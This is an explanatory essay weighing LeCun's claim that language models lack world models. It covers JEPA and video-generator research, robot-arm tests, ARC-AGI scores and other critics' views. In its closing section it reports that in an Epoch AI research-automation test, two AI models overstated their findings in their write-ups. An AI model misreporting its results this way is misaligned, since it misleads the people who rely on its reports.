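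The theorem applies to any architecture and any kind of training, but agents built on language models only partly meet its assumptions. Cifuentes (2026) has since removed two of those assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

| Assumption | Language-model agents |
|---|---|
| The environment has finitely many states and its rules don't change | Reasonable for a sandbox, but not for the live web |
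| The agent can get from any state to any other | False if an action is irreversible, such as sending an email |
| The agent sees the whole state | Usually false, but Cifuentes extends the theorem to partial views |
| The agent always acts the same way in the same situation | Usually false, but Cifuentes allows random choices if δ is below one half |
| The failure rate is at most δ for all goals with up to n subgoals | Not established |

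The last assumption matters most. The proof needs only a small family of goals, but they are odd ones like the door game, and agent benchmarks don't include them. Agents also fail more often as tasks get longer, so δ rises with n. If each subgoal had a constant 1% risk of failure, the guarantee would be strongest at about 100 subgoals, where it would limit the error to about 0.12 for a P of 0.5.

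The theorem supports LeCun's view that human-level AI needs a world model. It also weakens his argument against language models, because a world model can be implicit in how an agent acts and doesn't need a separate module. If an agent built on a language model can reach varied goals that take many steps in some environment, that is evidence that it has a predictive model of that environment.

### Language models as simulators

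A more direct test is to describe a state and an action to a language model and ask for the next state. MAKER's small model predicted next states when it gave the new position of the disks with every move in the Towers of Hanoi. So did the models in the running-sum test, where the total is the state and each new number is an action. The best results on both tasks were good, but the rules were simple and fully stated.

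Vafa and colleagues' taxi study also tested GPT-4 on logic puzzles in which three people sit in three seats and each statement rules out some arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two different sets of statements left the same arrangements possible, it allowed the same further statements only 21% of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the score is out of date, but it shows that a language model can also give right answers without consistently tracking the state.

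The orbit study tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three reasoning-trained models from 2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt referred to the forces only as "outcomes". The masses are constant within a solar system, so a model that applied Newton's law could multiply one known force by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, then divide by the square of the distance at any other position to get the force there. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor.

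These models could all state Newton's law, so the physics wasn't missing from their training text, but they failed to recognise that it applied. The test was small, and much stronger models have come out since, but it distinguishes having a fact available from using it to predict without being told to.

Developers are also building language models to serve as world models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents "language world models" for general agents. Such a model could let an agent simulate an action in text before taking it, the step LeCun says agents lack.

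### The version of the claim that survives

The claim that "language models have no world model" is false if it means that next-token training produces no internal map of anything, because Othello-GPT has one. It is also false if it means that such training can't produce rules for getting from one state to the next. Othello-GPT contains many such rules, and language models can apply stated rules for hundreds of steps.

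The taxi and orbit studies strongly support a narrower claim, that accurate next-token prediction doesn't guarantee a single coherent model that a network will apply to new tasks. This gives LeCun a reason to distrust fluent answers about physical situations, but no reason to think the gaps are permanent, since more varied routes and better inputs closed some of them without changing the basic method of prediction. His claim that words alone are not enough remains open for the physical world, because the successes come from games and puzzles whose rules and states can be written completely in symbols, unlike the motion of water in a full glass on a tilting tray.

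## Models trained on images, video and action

A network can learn how water moves in a tilting glass by training on video instead of written descriptions. Premise 3 of LeCun's argument, that text carries too little information, doesn't apply to such networks. His case against video-trained networks depends on premise 6, that predicting raw data piece by piece works for text but fails for pictures and video.

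### Two ways to add pictures

A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), so a program must first turn an image or video into such a sequence. It usually cuts each image or frame into squares and turns each square into a vector. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a frame of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 vectors, and a clip of 16 such frames becomes 3,136.

One method adds vision to a trained language model. A separate vision network, called an encoder, turns each square of an image into a vector, and a small connecting network converts the vectors into a form the language model can use alongside ordinary tokens. Further training teaches the combined system to answer questions about pictures, but it still produces only text. LeCun called these systems "basically hacks" on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said they had not been trained on video and didn't understand intuitive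 physics, and that developers were using language "as a crutch" to make up for poor vision.

The other method trains one network on text, images and video from the start, often to predict pictures as well as words. Google said its first Gemini models, announced in 2023, were built to be multimodal from the start, and *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents Nvidia's "omnimodal" models for robots and other machines. LeCun told Fridman that combining vision and language in training would work eventually. He thought it was too early, arguing that cats and dogs, which have no language, understand the world better than any language model.

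LeCun's own group at Meta used the add-on method in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), connecting a language model to a video encoder that had been trained without any text. The combined system set records on several video question-answering tests for systems with about 8 billion weights. LeCun's complaint must therefore be about what the encoder learns before it is connected to a language model.

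### Why a frame is harder to predict than a word

A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no network can do this for every possible video frame. The simplest way around the problem is to predict one frame and penalise the squared error of each pixel. Suppose a ball at the top of a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left will be 1 if the ball goes that way and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected penalty for predicting p is

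½(1 − p)² + ½p²

This is lowest when p is ½, so the best prediction is a faint ball on both sides, a frame that will never occur.

Diffusion, the method behind many current video generators, avoids this. In training, a program adds random noise to real frames and the network learns to remove it. To make a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. The random starting point helps determine which way the ball goes, so the result shows one sharp ball. The network draws samples from the distribution of possible frames without having to list them all. LeCun said in 2024 that nobody knew how to represent such distributions "in ways that are useful", but that is no longer true for generating video.

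LeCun's other objection is that generators waste effort on unpredictable, irrelevant detail. A driver can't predict how roadside leaves will move on a windy day and doesn't need to, but a generator has to draw them. He argues that a network trained to reconstruct such detail doesn't learn good general features. Assran and colleagues give some evidence for this. They compared networks on recognising movements in short clips, with each network's weights frozen and a small classifier trained on top. VideoMAEv2, which learns by filling in missing pixels, scored 56%, and the first V-JEPA, which predicts representations, scored 74%. But the VideoMAEv2 figure comes from earlier literature, so the two classifiers may have differed.

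Work from Apple suggests that predicting pixels does teach a network something useful. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first trained a network to predict pixels, then froze it and trained a second network to predict the first one's representations. The second network set records on video tests, though it was still trained to predict representations, as LeCun recommends.

### How JEPA learns

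JEPA predicts an abstract representation of what is missing. V-JEPA 2 trains on video as follows:

1. A program hides some patches of a clip.
2. An encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
3. A second encoder turns the whole clip into vectors, which serve as targets.
4. A predictor receives the first encoder's output and the positions of the hidden patches, and estimates the target vectors there.
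5. Training adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the distance between the estimates and the targets.

Because the encoders produce the targets, they can leave out unpredictable details. For example, the representation might record that leaves are moving but not where each leaf is.

The same freedom lets the network reach zero error without learning anything. If both encoders output a row of zeros for every clip, the predictor only has to predict zeros. Researchers call this collapse, and much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing it.

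Contrastive methods also show the network pairs of unrelated images and push their representations apart. V-JEPA 2 doesn't use such pairs. Its second encoder's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's, and training never adjusts them directly. This works in practice, but LeCun wrote in his 2025 slides that "we don't completely understand why".

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, replaced these tricks with an explicit penalty. Their network predicts the representation of the next frame from the current one and an action, and training minimises

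‖ẑ − z‖² + λ × SIGReg(Z)

Here ẑ is the predicted representation, z is the actual one, and Z is a whole batch of representations. SIGReg projects the batch onto about a thousand random directions and measures how far the values along each one depart from a bell curve. A collapsed network gives the same value every time, which is far from a bell curve, so it receives a large penalty. λ sets how much the penalty counts.

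LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. On simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position, it planned up to 48 times as fast as an earlier system built on a large vision network. Its prediction error rose sharply when an object teleported but did not rise significantly when one changed colour. It did worse than its rivals on the simplest task, moving between two rooms, and it can plan only a short way ahead.

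*LeVJEPA* (Kuhn, Maes and colleagues, 2026) applied the same penalty to ordinary video. Three of the co-authors, including LeCun, work at AMI. With between a twentieth and a fifth of the computation, LeVJEPA's encoders matched or beat encoders trained on the same data by V-JEPA 2's method. Most of the saving came from discarding 95% of the patches during training, which also raised accuracy on an image-recognition test from 34% to 48%. These comparisons used a fairly small set of videos, so it's unclear whether the advantage holds at V-JEPA 2's full scale.

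JEPA doesn't automatically solve the problem of the ball on the ridge. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic version, points out that the original V-JEPA makes a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. The encoder can ignore the leaves, but a robot trying to catch the ball has to account for which way it might go. If the representation includes the ball's position, a single prediction has to be a compromise between left and right, much as it was with pixels. LeCun's design deals with this by giving the predictor an extra input, a latent variable, which selects one of the possible futures. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel don't use such a variable in training.

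### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They then froze its encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, including failed attempts. This predictor estimates how the scene's representation will change after a given movement. To act, the program samples hundreds of possible movements, predicts their results, and refines the ones whose predicted results come closest to the representation of a photograph of the goal. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

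The team tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a vision-language-action model that takes in pictures and an instruction or goal and outputs robot movements. Octo had learned by imitation from over a million robot recordings, and the team trained it further on the full dataset from which V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts.

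| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The V-JEPA 2 researchers also tried Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, as the world model in one of the laboratories. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. It grasped the box in 20% of attempts and never succeeded at the other grasping and placing tasks. This is the most direct evidence for LeCun's view that predicting every detail is a bad basis for planning. The evidence is limited because supporters of V-JEPA 2's method adapted Cosmos themselves, in what they believed was the first attempt to control a robot with it, and because that version of Cosmos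 is now two generations old.

V-JEPA 2 also needed a good deal of human help. For picking and placing, people supplied photographs of two intermediate stages, and the program switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. The team manually tried several camera positions before finding one that worked. They also report that errors accumulate when the predictor feeds on its own output, so it can't plan reliably over long stretches. Premise 4 therefore applies to LeCun's own design as well. The remedy is to observe the scene again after each movement, much as a software agent reads an error message before it continues. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that raised the success rate at grasping by 20 percentage points.

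### Spotting the impossible

Developmental psychologists test babies by showing them something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and measuring whether they look longer. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) gave the first V-JEPA a similar test. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, and counted it as correct when its prediction error was higher for the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%.

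V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer animations, but only 66% and 62% on two other sets. A version trained on 128 hours of video still beat chance on IntPhys. VideoMAEv2 and two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks.

This supports LeCun's claim that predicting representations can teach a network some physics, but the comparison with language models is limited. Garrido and colleagues couldn't measure the language models' prediction errors, so they asked the models which video was impossible, which is a different task. Both language models date from 2024, and the researchers say the results don't mean such models can't learn intuitive physics. V-JEPA also did no better than untrained networks at judging collisions or whether solid objects can pass through each other, and it showed a grasp of gravity in one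 set of videos but not in another.

### Video generators as world models

In his 2025 slides LeCun wrote that generative architectures "DO NOT Work for Images and video". Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) present the best evidence against this in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and a written instruction, and found that it could do many tasks it had not been trained for, such as outlining objects, removing a background or showing which objects float. Given ten attempts at each five-by-five maze, it moved a circle to the goal without crossing a wall at least once in 78% of the mazes. Its predecessor, released about half a year earlier, did so in 14%.

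Veo 3 was less accurate than specialised programs at the older tasks. It scored 0.77 at finding edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo receives them, and that model probably solved some of the puzzles, such as Sudoku. It probably didn't solve the mazes, because Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own couldn't reliably solve them from the picture.

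A generator is a world model in the strict sense only if it also takes actions as input. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, produces each new frame in response to a user's controls, so the user can walk around an invented landscape. Maes, LeCun and colleagues cite several earlier generators of this kind that model video games such as Minecraft. Agents that practised inside these models needed less experience of the real game, so generative prediction can support action in at least some visual worlds.

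The physical world is harder to model, and realistic video can hide mistakes. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested video generators against films of 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. A generator receives the first three seconds of a film, or only the last frame of that clip, and must produce the next five seconds. The Physics-IQ score measures how closely the generated video matches the real one in where, when and how much things move. The researchers filmed each experiment twice, and a score of 100% means that the generated video is as close to the real one as the two real ones are to each other. In January 2025 the best generator scored 29.5%, and how realistic a video looked had no relation to its score.

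By June 2026 *Cosmos 3* reported 43.8% when its largest model started from one frame and 59.7% when it started from video. These scores need some caution, because a low score can result from bad instructions as well as bad physics. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear or wrong instructions for about a third of the videos. When they corrected these, cleaned up the films and changed the scoring, the ranking of six generators shifted, and the leader fell to third.

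Newer tests that don't rely on those films still find that generated videos look much better than their physics. In *Principia* (September 2026), six leading generators scored about 0.8 for visual quality, but none exceeded 0.45 for obeying physical laws. Larger versions of the same generator sometimes did worse on a particular law. Models that answer questions about video also did poorly at noticing violations, and the best of them told correct videos from faulty ones 67% of the time. *PhyRubric* (November 2026) gives Seedance 2.5 the highest joint score for showing the requested event and getting its physics right, at 44%, followed by Veo 3.1 at 36%. It also reports that older tests gave high physics scores to videos that left out the difficult event altogether.

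These failures show that a model can make convincing video without understanding physics. Generative training may still produce that understanding, since scores on Physics-IQ have risen considerably. *Apple-π* (2026) concludes that large-scale video training gives generators useful physical knowledge, but that they seem to need further training in reasoning to use physical laws reliably. The tests don't show whether JEPA would do better, because they score generated video and V-JEPA doesn't generate any.

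The two approaches have also been combined. *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a 2025 contest based on Physics-IQ. The entry used V-JEPA 2 to assess the physical plausibility of video generated autoregressively by MAGI-1, and improved the generator's physics by about 6%. *Cosmos 3* raised its own scores to 48.9% and 63.4% with a later version of this method, which chooses the best of several candidates. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2 captures weight and friction only to a limited extent.

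### The dishwasher and the learner driver

LeCun repeated his usual examples in a September 2026 lecture at ECCV, a European conference on computer vision. According to Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, an edited Chinese transcript, he said that engineers can build robots physically able to do what a cat does, but can't make them clever enough to do it by themselves. He said there was still no general household robot and no Level 5 car, which could drive itself anywhere a person could. He again advised researchers to stop working on generative models and language models.

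Waymo has offered the public rides without a human driver in the Phoenix area since 2020. Its cars work at Level 4, meaning they drive themselves within a limited area and set of conditions. LeCun said in the lecture that cars close to this level depend on extensive engineering, including explicit, hand-designed world models, and not on imitating huge numbers of human drivers. If he is right, their success is evidence that world models are useful, but little evidence about whether a network can learn one by generative prediction.

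LeCun's comparison with a teenager is also about how fast a driver learns. He pointed out that companies have billions of hours of recordings from cars and of expert drivers' actions, while a seventeen-year-old needs about 20 hours of practice.

A seventeen-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours has already had about 100,000 hours of experience with moving objects, roads and other people, at 16 waking hours a day. V-JEPA 2 is a fairer comparison than a driverless car because it also learned in two stages, with over a million hours of general video followed by 62 hours on the robot. The second stage was only about three times as long as the teenager's driving practice, but afterward the arm could grasp a cup just 65% of the time, and grasping a cup is much simpler than driving. The first stage was about ten times as long as all the teenager's waking hours, so LeCun's complaint about the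 efficiency of machine learning also applies to his own system.

Robotics researchers have not settled on LeCun's method. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) builds a robot controller on a JEPA encoder, but it also describes several recent controllers that start from pretrained video generators. Training one of these to predict future frames improved the robot's actions even when the controller no longer predicted frames in use. The computation wasted on detail matters less in that case, because it is needed only during training. A survey, *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), cites an experiment that supports LeCun's view, in which networks trained to predict held more information relevant to action than networks trained to reconstruct.

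### Whether a capable robot would refute the argument

If a robot does learn to clear the table in an unfamiliar kitchen, what this means for LeCun's argument depends on how the robot learned.

| What controls the robot | Premise 3: text is too poor | Premise 6: generative prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained on text alone | Refuted | Not tested |
| One network that predicts words, pictures and actions | Not refuted | Refuted |
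| A JEPA with a planner | Not refuted | Supported if generative networks with the same data and computation do worse |
| A video generator with a JEPA as judge | Not refuted | Weakened, since the generator does part of the work |

The first row is the least likely, since nobody is trying to train a household robot without pictures or movements. Most successes would therefore be compatible with the scaling reading of "dead end", which holds that bigger models trained only on text will not be enough. LeCun could fairly count this as support for his view, but few developers still argue that such models will be enough.

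The outcome in the second row would be much worse for LeCun's argument. A network that writes words and robot movements one token at a time is autoregressive, even if "language model" may not be the right name for it. If such a network could do housework, the advice to abandon generative models would have been wrong, and the lack of video in early language models would have been a gap in their training data. LeCun would then have to argue from efficiency, by showing that a JEPA could learn the same work from far fewer hours of practice.

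## How the sceptics differ on what is missing

A housework robot of that kind would challenge LeCun's view more than those of several other critics, who doubt language models for different reasons. Some of these differences are hard to see because the critics share the term "world models". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman tackles AI's missing link*, reports that the pioneers of AI are increasingly all working on world models. Marketplace's *Large language models versus world models* (2025) reports that their approaches differ. LeCun wants a network that learns to predict abstract states, Fei-Fei Li builds systems that generate three-dimensional scenes, and Gary Marcus wants people to write some of the world's rules into the program.

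### Symbols and rules

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks language models lack explicit symbols and rules. A conventional program applies the rule "if A is B's parent, then B is A's child" to any two people, even if neither has been mentioned before. A neural network that learned the rule from examples may apply it reliably only to cases like those examples. Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines a network that recognises patterns with a symbolic part that works with logic and code.

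In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a robot study by Duggan and colleagues as evidence. Their neurosymbolic system had not seen the four-block version of a block-moving task in training but succeeded at it 78% of the time, while two vision-language-action models failed to complete it. The neurosymbolic system also used nearly a hundred times less energy. However, moving blocks according to fixed rules suits a symbolic planner, and Marcus himself calls the approach a starting point and not a panacea.

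Marcus's tone has changed more than his theory. In *A knockout blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he described reasoning models as the latest attempts to rescue language models from their inherent limitations. That same year he said that the models, however large, "have never been worthy of our trust" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2025). A year later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which writes down rules and symbols for itself while it works out an unfamiliar game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and the news "extraordinarily vindicating", but added that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, or much about how the system works.

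Astra supports Marcus's claim that symbols matter, but it counts against his claim that people have to build them in, unless OpenAI built them in without disclosing it. At the end of 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to making a Nobel-level discovery. In September 2026, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. One task, turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form that a computer can check, looks much closer after the autumn's results in mathematics.

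### Goals and experience

Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, and has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they set out what they call the big world hypothesis. It gives an argument of this form:

1. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents.
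2. An agent can therefore have only a rough approximation of the world.
3. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep adjusting it.
4. A language model's weights stay fixed after training.

Conclusion: a language model lacks something essential to a mind, however much its developers teach it beforehand.

Sutton thinks the same reasoning rules out synthetic data (training examples that a program generates), because a small program can only produce a small world. His interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to keep correcting those simulators against the real road, and that an agent should learn and correct its own simulator.

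The first three steps make a good case for continual learning. The fourth describes how developers use language models today, and some of what Sutton and Javed say suggests that this could change. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm, and Javed would apply their algorithms by training a new foundation model from scratch. Javed also accepts that the coding tool Cursor already does a crude form of continual learning, since its developers update the weights of its autocomplete model from what users do. Their objection is therefore to freezing a network, which token prediction doesn't require.

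Sutton also says that language models lack a goal. He says that no animal learns from examples of correct output. A child who hears that the capital of France is Paris has not been shown how to move the tongue to say it, and has to find out by trying. A model that learns only by imitation is given the correct token at every step. This objection is weaker against reasoning-trained models, which learn from the results of their own attempts, although they stop learning when training ends.

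Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, carried the headline that the father of reinforcement learning "thinks LLMs are a dead end". Sutton was warmer in the 2026 interview, where he called them "an amazing scientific breakthrough" and put the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", but he still expects something else to supply the rest. One reply to the earlier interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, accused him of essentialism, the habit of inferring that models can never do one thing because they don't do another. The criticism is fair where a test of the ability exists. For example, Sutton told Sequoia that there were no instances of a system learning a model and then planning with it, though he half expected a counterexample, and V-JEPA 2 is one. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered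 for itself, is easier to defend.

Sutton and Marcus disagree about what to build. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods which improve with more computation, such as search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that depend on human knowledge of a subject. Marcus asks for that kind of knowledge. Sutton says that prior knowledge and learning should be compatible in principle, but that in practice researchers who love human knowledge end up neglecting learning. He thinks language models illustrate both halves of the lesson, because they used an enormous amount of computation but also rely on a limited supply of human-written text.

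Sutton and LeCun disagree about reinforcement learning. Both want an agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it. But in his September 2025 slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning with a world model, except for corrections when a plan fails. In his design, the agent learns mostly by watching, and its designers supply the goal as an objective function to minimise. Sutton thinks the agent should learn mainly by acting and receiving rewards. A household robot that learned mainly by watching video would support LeCun's view, while one that needed years of trial and error would support Sutton's.

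### Generalisation, work and space

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, has changed his mind more than the others. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, and that this might take a model past human performance. In November 2025 he told Patel that the models generalise dramatically worse than people. He described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said a new age of research was beginning. He said another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do.

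Sutskever thinks language models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world. A second student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect the second to have the better career. The models train on so many contest problems that their scores are a poor guide to how well they will do other work. Sutskever has not said publicly how he hopes to fix this.

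Patel worries that the models can't learn on the job. In his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending the student away at the first mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played either, and he concludes that no notes would be good enough. In their interview, he differed from Sutton over the remedy, defending the view that language models could be the foundation for learning from experience.

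Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet labelled image collection and now runs World Labs, thinks the missing ingredient is spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. In her November 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she called language models "wordsmiths in the dark". She wants world models that generate consistent scenes, accept many kinds of input, and respond to actions. LeCun, another prominent advocate of world models, would agree that they should respond to actions, but he disagrees with Li about how to build them and tells researchers to abandon generative models.

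The table compares these views with those of LeCun and François Chollet, whose test is discussed next. Except for Marcus's bet, the entries in the last column are inferences from what each critic has said.

| Critic | What is missing | Do language models stay as a component? | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Planning with a learned, abstract world model | Yes, as an interface | A generative network that learns physical work as well as a JEPA does from the same data |
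| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules, some of them written by people | Yes, as half of a hybrid | AI managing eight of the ten tasks in his bet by the end of 2027 |
| Sutton | Goals and constant learning from experience | Not in their frozen form | A frozen model that keeps up with a changing job for years |
| Chollet | Learning new skills from little experience, partly by searching for programs | Yes, to guide the search | A model without such a search learning any new skill as efficiently as people do |
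| Sutskever | Generalisation as good as a person's | Unclear | Larger models closing the gap between test scores and useful work |
| Li | Spatial intelligence | Yes, alongside models of space | A text-trained model that handles space as well as one trained on scenes |
| Patel | Learning on the job | Yes, as a foundation | Models with notes and long contexts improving over months as employees do |

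Several of these views could be right at once, and some of the results in the last column would refute only one critic. For example, a robot that learned from video but stopped learning once it left the factory would meet Li's requirement but not Sutton's.

### A test built from a theory

Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can raise a system's skill by adding training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead. ARC Prize, the foundation he started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, maintains a series of tests based on this idea.

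A puzzle in the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each a "before" and an "after". The solver must work out the rule, such as "every enclosed area turns yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Chollet's preferred method is to search for a short program that turns every "before" into its "after". This is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 50 possible operations at each step, there are about 15.6 billion six-step programs. Chollet therefore wants neural networks to guide the search. If a network could narrow each step to the three most likely operations, only 729 programs would be left.

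ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes these two versions as tests of passive fluid intelligence, and the third as a test of adapting to new interactive environments. ARC Prize (2026) launched the third version, a set of small games, on 25 March. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people need the first time they play. A score of 100% means finishing every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

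The best scores for the first two versions come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Version | What it tests | Early score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Inferring a rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with harder rules designed to resist brute force | 3% (o3, 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Exploring, modelling, finding a goal and planning | 0.51% (March 2026) | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the setup |

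Chollet's opinion of language models has changed with their scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark. In 2024, GPT-4o scored only 5% on the first version. When OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% that December, and 87.5% with 172 times the computation, Willison (2024) quoted him as saying that it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". The same model then scored only 3% on the second version, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (January 2026) concluded in *ARC Prize 2025* that the models' reasoning was still limited by how well their knowledge covered the problem.

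Eight months later GPT-6 Astra did very well at games it had never seen. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It worked out each game's mechanics, wrote them down as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves.

The scores depend heavily on what the model can retain between moves. In the standard setup, it can carry forward only the notes it writes. With a provider's adapter, it keeps its earlier reasoning, and the program condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for both setups, and the table adds ARC Prize's own figures.

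| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard setup is better for comparing companies. The adapter is closer to the conditions people play under, since they remember what they were thinking a move ago. OpenAI had made this point in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The gap supports Patel's emphasis on memory, but closing it required enabling two settings, and the memory only had to last for one game.

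Schema, the software Zeng and colleagues built around a language model, makes the model write each game's mechanics as a program, test that program against everything it has seen so far, and plan inside it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% in the normal way and 95.35% with Schema, without any change to its weights. This is good evidence for Chollet and Marcus, who both think explicit programs are important. Yet within about two months, a more capable model, Astra, was building compact symbolic models without Schema's instructions. This is what we would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson, since the model produced by itself something like the structure that people had worked out by hand.

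Purely symbolic methods have scored lower but cost very little. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program search with no neural network. It scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with a winning score of 24.03% the year before. The hybrid did better than either part, as Marcus would expect. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% on hidden puzzles with a system that ran offline, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this earned the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

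ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing what LeCun means by planning, because a player has to learn how actions change an unfamiliar world and then use that knowledge to reach a goal. Astra's result is therefore strong evidence against his claim that language models can't do this in any setting. The games are turn-based and take place on a grid, so the result doesn't test his claims about continuous, physical environments.

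It is less clear that the models now learn as efficiently as people. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its score counts the actions taken in each game but not the training beforehand. Keeping the test games hidden prevents a model from memorising solutions, but developers can still train it on thousands of games of the same kind. A person who had practised that much would also do well. Under Chollet's theory, how efficiently a skill is learned depends partly on the prior knowledge and practice it took. Sutskever would compare such a model to his student who practised for 10,000 hours.

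### Invention and judgement

With scores on ARC-AGI-2 close to the maximum, the foundation is preparing a fourth version for early 2027. Faisal reports that it will address the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind similarly argues, in a paper summarised by IT之家, that language models cannot make the creative leaps that human geniuses make. In his view, they need to run simulations of the physical world to develop an intuition for it before they derive a formula or write code.

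Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested directly whether models can invent in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and paid for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's produced 2%. Both models also overstated their findings in their write-ups.

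The test covered one method and two models, so the percentages are weak evidence about research in general. It is also hard to repeat, because the training data of any model trained after the method was published may describe it. Two newer models that had already been exposed to the method did better but still didn't fully solve the task.

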